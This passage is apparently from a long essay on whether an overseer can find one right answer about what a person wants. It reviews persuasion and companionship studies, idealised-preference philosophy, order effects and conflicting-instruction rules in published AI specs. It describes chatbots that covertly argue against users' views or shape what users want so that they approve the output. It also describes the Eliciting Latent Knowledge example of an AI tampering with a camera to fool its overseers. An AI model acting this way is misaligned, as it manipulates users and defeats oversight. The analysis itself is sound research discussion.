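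Showing people the figures made their choices match the chosen model closely, and so did training them. Changing only the question helped in some settings but not others. In a follow-up, people trained on one game did not follow the model in a new one, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

This is as innocent as training examiners to use the same marking scheme, which makes their marks easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change only how people expressed their wants, and they kept the points in the game fixed. But if a developer trains raters in this way, a good match between their answers and her model is no longer evidence that the model describes how people normally choose.

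### How far can a conversation move someone?

Real people are harder to persuade than Bob, who changes his mind completely after one dose of content. The largest experiments concern political persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

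In those experiments, people had a conversation in which the AI argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

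Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that there is no evidence of large effects outside studies. This is reassuring about elections, but less so about the essay writer. Economic policy may never come up in her conversations with the chatbot, but she discusses the tone of her essay in every message, so the chatbot has constant opportunities to affect what she wants from it.

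Opinions about policy are also different from wants. Someone can change her mind about whether a tax will raise wages while wanting the same things from the economy. Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to testing wants in their last experiment, in which an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The donors may have come to care more about children in need, or they may have cared all along and learned that this charity was a good way to help.

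### Have assistants changed what people want?

A few recent studies measure wants more directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people want to discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People could choose both an AI and a human for personal issues. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

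The change depended on the subject, which Shi and colleagues had assigned at random.

| Daily conversations about | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This is fairly good evidence that personal conversations with an AI made people want more of them, but it has limits. Shi and colleagues excluded more than half of the 2,539 people they enrolled, and the remaining groups differed at the start, though they allowed for this in their analysis. They also asked people what they would choose rather than observing whom they turned to.

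In the laboratory experiments, people spent five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. In that group, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. In the group that talked to the AI, the share rose only slightly, from about 68% to 70.1%.

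People's preferences may have changed because they learned something. Those who talked to a stranger found that person less judgemental than they had expected, and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected. Similarly, a diner who tries a new dish and orders it again has changed her preference without anyone manipulating her.

Not every change looks like learning. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly adjusted an AI model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. In the larger of two trials, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones, and the gap fell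 to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They were no more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking". An overseer who relies on ratings from the first session would overestimate how engaging people will find these versions later. Asking people whether they want to continue would not be much better, since that desire may grow as their enjoyment fades. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly reports that over three weeks, flattering AI changed how people felt about dealing with each other.

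Some wants seem much more stable. *PRISM-X* showed 530 people the description of ideal AI behaviour that each had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Showing people their old answers probably encouraged agreement, especially since raters often accept choices they never made. But general wishes about how an AI should behave may well last longer than a view about the tone of one essay.

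Developers rarely look for such changes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most ways of training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences, although people's goals can shift over months of use. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes looking for people who start with similar aims, see different sequences of AI suggestions, and end up with different aims. It warns that ordinary changes of mind can look similar, though a developer who assigned the sequences at random could tell the two apart.

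### Teachers and doctors change wants too

Good teachers make pupils want to read, and good doctors persuade patients to want treatment they had dreaded. Few people think teachers and doctors should never change what people want, so it would be odd to demand this of an AI. Carroll and colleagues agree that changing people for the better may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also note that whatever a social media system shows people will influence them somehow. Similarly, the essay writer's chatbot has to show her some draft first, and that draft will influence her.

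This objection defeats the idea that an AI should never influence what people want, but it does not show that all influence is harmless, because people also object to some of what teachers and doctors do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. For example, a doctor can persuade a patient by explaining the risks of refusing treatment, but inventing a risk would be manipulation. The distinction is useful, but it does not cover the order of the essay writer's drafts, which involves neither a reason nor a lie. A later section considers the further rules developers need for such cases.

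People also seem to resist AI systems less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose position they think is fixed. If he is right, a patient may question her doctor's advice more than the same advice from a chatbot.

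The most important difference for oversight is who judges the result. A school does not rely on a pupil's own opinion of how well she has learned to write, because another teacher can read her work. A patient can get a second opinion, and a blood test does not depend on how much she likes her doctor. But the usual test of the chatbot's essay is whether the essay writer approves of it. If the chatbot has taught her to like the kind of essay it writes best, she will approve whether or not the lesson did her any good.

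## Can one ask what the person would endorse on reflection?

Diana, tired on her sofa, hates it when her AI trainer nudges her to exercise, but with a clear head she might approve. The essay writer, given time to think, might notice that her chatbot had taught her to like the kind of essay it writes best, and she might reject that preference. An overseer who doubts the answer a person gives today can therefore ask what she would say under better conditions. Irving and Askell define the right answer this way, and philosophers worked on the idea long before anyone applied it to AI. If this works, there is again one right answer that doesn't change when somebody rewords the question or shows her another draft.

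### A better-informed self

A man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks holds water but that actually holds bleach. He wouldn't want to if he knew, so perhaps what counts is what he would want if he were fully informed. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author discuss this example and point out a problem with that standard. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of him would already know them and so wouldn't want to look.

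Several philosophers avoid this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. The informed filmgoer knows that his ordinary self doesn't know the film times, and wants that self to look them up.

David Lewis gave a similar account of value in 1989, in which something is valuable, roughly, if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith held in 1994 that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do. Unlike Lewis's account, Smith's requires fully rational people to agree about what to do in the same circumstances.

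None of the three was trying to say what a person wants. Railton was defining what is good for a person, which may be something she currently dislikes. An overseer can still use the idea to interpret what Diana wants, by counting as her wants whatever a better-informed Diana would want the actual Diana to want.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It includes only the wishes on which this extrapolation converges. Commenting on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might handle the man with the bleach. The AI builds a model that predicts his decisions, separates what he ultimately values from what he believes, and replaces his beliefs with its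 own better ones. It then runs the model again, which now predicts that he would choose water.

Yudkowsky grants that an accurate model of a human would be messy, and that extracting coherent wishes from it is not trivial. One step is to separate the person's values from their beliefs, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot settle how to do this.

crazy88 and the co-author think that CEV can survive some objections that would sink a philosophical definition. A definition has to be right in every case, while a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough. This is fair, but a method can be roughly accurate only if there is an answer for it to approximate.

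### A chain of delegates

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, starts with a problem that seems to have little to do with wants. An AI guards a diamond using plans too complicated for anyone to follow, and people judge each plan by the video that the AI predicts a camera will record. A plan that tampers with the camera can produce a perfect video of the diamond in place when it is missing. The AI predicted the video, so it presumably has some representation of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using the information it has. But it may learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give, which is the failure that Friedl and colleagues later studied.

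They restrict the problem to questions that already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is going on. The question about the diamond qualifies. If an AI assembled a strawberry from scratch, "Is that really a strawberry?" would not qualify, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. The AI should still be able to tell people that it did not grow on a strawberry plant. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is "way outside the scope", because judging a distant future might require facts nobody could explain to us and concepts we don't have.

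The AI still needs some way to choose between plans. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest that it should keep people safe and leave the hard questions to their future selves. Suppose the essay writer's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight.

1. The AI predicts what would follow from each plan. Each future contains people to whom she could hand over her judgement, usually herself tomorrow.
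2. She asks narrow questions about these people. Has she eaten? Is she hurt? Is the woman on the camera really her? She then picks the one whose judgement she would most trust. If she misses a meal in the future with the unlocked door, she will probably pick the version of herself behind the locked one.
3. This delegate picks a delegate of her own by asking the same sort of questions. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict what she would say.
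4. The AI repeats the process many times, then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Today's essay writer can judge only whether tomorrow looks all right. A delegate far along the chain may have had years to learn, and can have opinions about things today's writer doesn't understand. Any delegate can also hand over to somebody wiser, or to a machine.

The delegates in the chain ask the AI about things like meals and injuries, and judge for themselves what is good. But when the essay writer decides whom to trust, she is still answering a question about what she wants, which no camera or sensor can answer. The chain breaks one large question about her wants into many small ones that she may find easier, but every answer after the first is the AI's prediction of what somebody would say.

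Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence that people can use later. They also assume that people will accept a future in which AI systems look after the basics and mostly wait for people to work out what is good, and that both the AI and the people can reason sensibly about the situation. The AI must be able to answer conditional questions, such as what the person would say next week if it did one thing today and another tomorrow, though Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is reasonable to ask. It doesn't need to predict in detail what distant delegates will want, because it can do a lot just by knowing that they would hate to be powerless.

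They also separate the person who judges a future from the people who live in it. Under this rule, an AI would gain nothing by turning Bob into a happy conspiracy theorist, because a Bob from some other future would do the judging, though someone would still have to choose which Bob.

### The paperclip advertisement

Narrow questions can miss a slow change in what somebody values. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips to be made. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. If she had asked the AI every evening whether she was fed, unhurt and still herself, it could truthfully have said yes each time, even though the delegates at the end of her chain love paperclips.

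They propose that the AI go by what she would conclude on average, across futures that look equally good to her now. Before she sees any advertisement, she doesn't much care which of many she watches, so the average includes a future version of her for each one. Almost all of these versions think that a world full of paperclips would be bad. The exception is the one who saw this particular advertisement, and her view barely affects the average, so no one has to detect the manipulation.

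Christiano and colleagues see a problem with averaging across possible conditions. Suppose that people slowly go mad if the air differs slightly from what they are used to. Most possible atmospheres would then drive a person mad, and the sane version of her would be the exception. They would therefore let the AI give more weight to conditions like those in which humans have always lived. They call the whole idea their current best guess and say that making it precise would be complicated.

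Another problem with averaging is that it gives a rare insight as little weight as a rare trick. If one book in a thousand would show her a real mistake in her thinking, the version of her who reads it is as rare as the one who saw the paperclip advertisement. Averaging also works only if most of the ways she might reflect lead to roughly the same view. If half the books she might read lead her to one view and half to the opposite view, the average is a compromise that no version of her holds.

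### Lives that someone has to live

A label on the bottle is enough to tell the man about the bleach, but the woman choosing between law and music needs to know what thirty years of each would be like for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that defining a person's wellbeing by her fully informed preferences is unworkable, partly because of cases like hers. As crazy88 and the co-author summarise the argument, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to live another with an open mind.

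An informed adviser might get round this by living one life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But a musician who suddenly remembers being a contented lawyer does not see that life as the lawyer saw it. The procedure might also drive the adviser insane, or she might conclude that her ordinary self is so limited that it would be better off dead. Even a sane adviser would give different advice at different times, and it is unclear which advice should count.

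crazy88 and the co-author reply with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Instead of one adviser who lives every life, an AI simulates many versions of the person, each of whom has developed differently, and they vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to forget anything, and the votes combine the conflicting advice. But no member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the others. The result also depends on who gets a seat. If most of her possible lives would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random would have a mad majority.

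Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Reviewing her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts two choices. A person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream by tasting each, because choosing one doesn't change her tastes. But when she chooses between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them, she is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. It takes a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

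Rosati also doubts that a person has to care what her adviser wants. A woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to have it.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. An overseer should probably use that version. To judge a draft, the essay writer needs to find out what the scholarship committee rewards and think for a bit longer, but she doesn't have to live out several careers. Her conclusion may still depend on what she reads and whom she talks to while she thinks.

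### Two essays in two orders

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should improve the conditions under which a person judges what she wants. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) reports his analogy with a watch. We check the battery because there is a correct time, which a better watch will show more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if what a person wants is whatever her informed self would say, no earlier fact about the want makes one way of informing her better than another.

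By this time Sobel was defending idealising, and he answers that its purpose is to give people accurate knowledge of their options. Someone running a careful ice cream tasting has people cleanse their palates and varies the order of the flavours, so that each taster learns what every flavour is really like. The organiser doesn't need to know beforehand which flavour anyone prefers.

Sobel's answer works for the ice cream and bleach examples, and it gives an overseer a good reason to tell the essay writer what the committee rewards. It helps less when what the writer learns first changes how she judges what she learns next. Varying the order doesn't help, because she can read each thing for the first time only once.

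Suppose she is wondering whether to write about her friend's secret at all, and an overseer gives her two essays to read. In one, a memoirist argues that people own the stories of their own lives. In the other, a woman describes reading about the worst year of her life in a friend's memoir.

If she reads the memoirist first, she sees the broken friendship as her own story. The second essay then strikes her as advice about tact, so she disguises the friend and keeps writing. If she reads the other woman first, she feels that the story belongs partly to her friend, and the memoirist seems to be making excuses, so she picks a different lesson to write about. Either way, she has read every word of both essays, believes nothing false, and still thinks she was right when she rereads them a month later.

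Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the memoirist's essay pulls her towards telling the story with a strength of 1, and the other essay pulls her away with a strength of 1. She gives half weight to any argument against the view she already holds.

| Read first | View after one essay | View after both | View after rereading both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The memoirist | +1 | +1 − ½ = +½ | +½ |
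| The woman in the memoir | −1 | −1 + ½ = −½ | −½ |

Both views are stable, because rereading gives the same total. Under this rule, the order decides the outcome only when each case is less than twice as strong as the other. If the memoirist's case were three times as strong, for example, reading the other essay first would put her at −1, the memoirist's essay would then add 1½, and she would end up at +½. She would favour telling the story whichever essay she read first.

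A defender of idealised preferences may call the half weight a bias that good reflection would remove. Removing it, though, makes the two pulls cancel and leaves her undecided. It also isn't obvious that the half weight is a bias, since someone who has come to think of her friend as part owner of the story has some reason to be less moved by talk of owning one's life.

The overseer could ask her which order she trusts. But each version of her is likely to favour the order she followed, because she thinks it began with the essay that got the matter right. If the overseer instead asks which order she would trust after further reflection, someone has to decide how she should reflect. The two versions disagree about this, and the facts they share do not settle it.

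### Is there a fact about what she would conclude?

The seemingly factual claim that she would tell the story if she read both essays doesn't specify which one she reads first. Philosophers often illustrate this problem by asking whether, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. Nothing seems to favour either answer. Lewis's theory makes both claims false, while Robert Stalnaker held that such claims are neither true nor false. Both views imply that neither "she would tell the story" nor "she would drop it" is true.

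It helps to specify the reading order. "If she read the memoirist first, she would tell the story" may well be true, and if the outcome also depends on how she slept, the overseer can specify that too. With enough detail the question becomes an ordinary factual one, though perhaps impossible to answer in practice. But the original idea was to ask what she would endorse under better conditions. Being well rested is plausibly better than being exhausted, while reading the memoirist first is no better than reading her second, so anyone who specifies that order is making a choice that nothing about the essay writer requires.

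An overseer could instead report the spread, saying that the essay writer would tell the story in 60% of the ways her reflection might go. That would also be a fact, but it depends on which cases the overseer counts, as do the percentages from raters who always pick the first reply.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Researchers can test whether real reflection depends on the order in which people consider cases, and philosophers are good subjects because they reflect for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) used versions of the trolley problem, among other cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the person. But people who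 read Push first often condemn the diversion too. The order influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had read Switch first, compared with 46% if they had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%. All of them had read the same cases by then, so the groups differed only in the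 order, much like the two versions of the essay writer.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They added a case called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. They measured how many participants gave the same moral rating to Switch and to the other case they read.

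| Who rated which cases | Rated alike, Switch first | Rated alike, Switch second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The specialists look worse than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, so the difference could be chance. The safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help. Already knowing the trolley problem didn't help either, nor did reporting a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

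Reflection didn't reduce the order effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

The wording of the options also affected philosophers' choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case it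 could be reasonable to change one's choice with the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording should then have had the same effect in whichever scenario people read second, but its effect there was weaker.

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later research has confirmed the order effects. The evidence for an effect on principles is weaker. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers accepted double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or Drop first, so the earlier gap did not reappear. However, the conditions were not quite the same, and few participants saw the version closest to the original. Even so, people's judgements about particular cases may be easier to change than their principles.

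The participants were also judging imaginary emergencies rather than deciding how to live. They thought for a minute or two, and nobody asked them a month later whether they stood by their answers. The experiments are good evidence that training and a short pause don't protect people from order effects, but they don't show how often a different order leads to a different lasting view, as it did for the essay writer. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if philosophers learned about the effect and could then reconsider, he didn't know. He thought this might shrink the effect, or strengthen it by making people try harder to be consistent.

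### Reasons to ask anyway

An overseer doesn't need every route of reflection to agree about everything, and she can test which questions they agree on. The essay writer can read the two essays for the first time in only one order, but the overseer can randomly assign 200 similar people to one order or the other. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second want to tell the story, the order matters. If the figure is 45% in both groups, that is encouraging, though the order could still have changed some people's answers in opposite directions, with the changes cancelling out.

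On many questions the routes will plainly agree. However the thirsty man reflects, he won't want the bleach, and both versions of the essay writer want to protect her friend's name. When every sensible route leads to the same want, nobody has to choose between them. Relying on this agreement is like applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which relies on choices that hold however the question is put, to considered answers. It shares that rule's weakness, because somebody has to say which routes are sensible, and a single strange one can undo the agreement.

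Another reply is to keep the reflection short. A day's thought has fewer turning points than a lifetime's, the person at the end of it is still recognisably the one who began, and an overseer can wait a day and ask. Longer chains give errors more chances to enter. Suppose that each daily handover in Christiano and colleagues' scheme carries a one in a thousand chance that the person trusts a delegate she shouldn't. A chain of seven days then has a 99.3% chance of containing no such error, but a chain of five years has only a 16% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent and that no later delegate notices a mistake and undoes it. People often do catch and undo mistakes, but a delegate whose values have already changed is less likely to see the problem.

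Short reflection is still subject to order effects, as the philosophers showed within minutes. Its main advantage is that anyone can check claims about it. If an overseer claims that the essay writer would choose the restrained draft after a day's thought, her choice may prove the overseer wrong by the next evening. It is much harder to see what could disprove a claim about what she would want after a thousand years.

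Christiano and colleagues appeal to ordinary life, comparing their chain to a bucket brigade, in which each person passes the water to the next. People already leave decisions to their future selves, who may have been changed by a book or a friend, and hope those selves will have good sense. A student choosing a university is partly choosing who she will become, and few people conclude that she should never change. Christiano and colleagues consider the risk that small errors will accumulate essentially inevitable, with or without AI.

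This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that trusting a later self is a strange new risk. But in ordinary life nobody searches through thousands of possible future selves for the one who looks most trustworthy, and such a search may select someone whose faults are unusually well hidden. Christiano and colleagues call this danger adverse selection and suggest that handing over to a range of people may then be better than picking one.

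The essay writer can also trust her later self even if she doesn't yet have an answer to discover. She can sensibly leave the decision about her friend's secret until tomorrow, and by then she may have a view that she fully endorses. But if her chatbot recommends something to read tonight, that recommendation may determine which view she ends up endorsing.

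## What can an overseer do when there is no single right answer?

The essay writer could wait until tomorrow to decide, but some requests need an immediate response. Suppose that on Sunday a man tells his AI assistant to refuse if he ever asks it to order fast food. On Thursday he gets home late and hungry and asks it to order a burger and chips. He remembers Sunday's instruction and wants the burger anyway. An overseer may later have to grade how the assistant responds.

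Some facts could settle the matter. If he made the rule for a diet that his doctor ended on Wednesday, the reason for it no longer applies. If he was thinking only of office lunches, the rule never covered Thursday's dinner. But suppose neither is true, and he made the rule for nights like this one.

People often contradict themselves in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. When two rewards are both far off, people plan to wait for the larger, later one, then change their minds as the smaller one gets close. One standard model multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate by a fraction. Suppose the burger is worth 6 to the man when he eats it, the benefit of skipping it is worth 10 but always comes later, and his fraction is one half.

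| When he decides | Value of the burger | Value of skipping it | What he prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday | 6 × ½ = 3 | 10 × ½ = 5 | Skipping it |
| Thursday | 6 | 10 × ½ = 5 | The burger |

In this model the man is the same on both days, and only the timing differs. An assistant that knew all these numbers could predict both instructions and still not know which to follow. People who regard the halving as a bias will side with Sunday's instruction, while those who think a man is entitled to care more about tonight than about next year will side with Thursday's.

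### Doing nothing

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that when people disagree about a question, an AI should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question for people to discuss further. If a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data. They concede that some decisions can't wait, such as whether a driver whose brakes have failed should dodge left or right. But for long-term safety, they think doing nothing is usually possible and "hopefully safe", because the result is what would happen if nobody had a powerful AI.

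This is a good argument about large and irreversible decisions. If an AI holds back from redesigning a country's power grid, people lose some benefits for a while but can usually go ahead later. The argument works less well for the burger, because doing nothing is what the man asked for on Sunday, so an assistant that waits is siding with that request.

Comparing this with a world without powerful AI doesn't help much either. In that world he might have phoned the restaurant himself, or he might have been too tired and gone to bed. Delay can also have drawbacks. If the restaurant closes at ten, waiting until eleven has the same effect as refusing. If he has diabetes, has already taken his insulin and has no food in the house, waiting could be dangerous.

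The assistant could try to compromise by placing an order that goes through in ten minutes unless he cancels, or by preparing one that lapses in ten minutes unless he confirms. Both give him time to think. But if he falls asleep, he gets a burger in the first case and nothing in the second, so somebody still has to choose the default.

Another difficulty is that an AI that acts only when every reasonable reading agrees may rarely act. Suppose the AI considers five readings of what its user wants, and a proposed action is acceptable under each one 90% of the time. If the readings are independent, the action will be acceptable under all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and under all ten of a set of ten only 35% of the time. Real readings overlap, so they would agree more often than this. Somebody still has to decide which readings count, as with Bernheim and Rangel's rule about choices that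 hold under every framing.

### Publishing a rule for reading requests

A developer can instead choose and publish a standard of interpretation. In its October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but it also expects its models to understand the intentions behind them.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an example from the Spec that closely resembles the burger case. A user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. GPT violates the Spec if it simply places the order, because that ignores his earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. In the reply OpenAI approves, GPT asks whether he intends this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

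Asking the user is sensible for the lava cake, because he objected only to impulse orders and is well placed to say whether this is one. But the man who wants a burger told his assistant to refuse. He could have asked for a reminder on Sunday and didn't, perhaps because he knew that when the night came he would call the order an exception. If the assistant asks him on Thursday, it lets him decide while hungry whether to lift a rule he set to restrain himself. Similarly, Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang, and asking him mid-song whether he wanted an exception would have defeated the purpose.

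Asking him may still be right, since many people think an adult can drop his own rules whenever he likes. But the assistant then relies on a view about which of his instructions has authority, and his answer can't establish that view.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems open to this complaint, because answering one question takes the user a few seconds and either answer is easy to follow. The case would be harder if the user had asked for lava cake on each of the last nine nights and called it an exception every time.

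OpenAI's other rules help with parts of the problem. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that GPT should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says so. One burger on Thursday would therefore not cancel the rule for Friday. GPT also must not let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If it concluded from fifty old orders that the man loves burgers, it could not use this to set Sunday's rule aside. But he asks for Thursday's burger explicitly, so this second rule does not cover that request.

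The ranking does not help here either. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but the man's two instructions come from the same user.

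OpenAI would let the assistant consider what he would endorse on reflection, but only as a reason to raise a point with him. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can consider how a user might respond to more information or a chance to think, and can mention, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. So the assistant could not refuse just because it predicted that he would regret the burger. This leaves open whether it could refuse because he had told it to.

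In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. Someone who asks for help with one piece of code probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices.

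Anthropic lists five considerations and leaves Claude to balance them, and on Thursday they conflict. The man's immediate desire is for a burger, and his final goal is presumably better health. Respecting his autonomy means letting him decide, but he made a different decision on each day. His wellbeing could favour either answer, since one burger does little harm but breaking his resolution may make him miserable. His unstated standards might include not being lectured by his phone.

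Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule with worked examples is easier for an overseer to check, because a rater can see from the conversation whether GPT asked before ordering. A model that relies on judgement may cope better with the tenth exception in a row, because it can consider the pattern. But two raters could agree that Claude considered everything relevant and still disagree about whether it should have ordered.

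In both cases a company has made a decision on the man's behalf. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for OpenAI not to veto burgers on health grounds. But when OpenAI rules out a flat refusal in the lava cake case, it is also deciding how far a person can use its product to bind himself.

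Publication does let users see that decision and object to it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the man can't be sure from reading it what his assistant will do on Thursday.

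### Judging the assistant by its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop making a person's preferences the target of alignment. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, in which an aligned AI satisfies its user's preferences as fully as it can. This approach assumes that preferences are static, complete and independent of context and of other people. According to the paper, it is unclear what alignment would mean once a person's preferences change or conflict, as the man's do.

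"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. An AI with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, while a general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The paper still supports learning reward functions, but only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other on a single scale.

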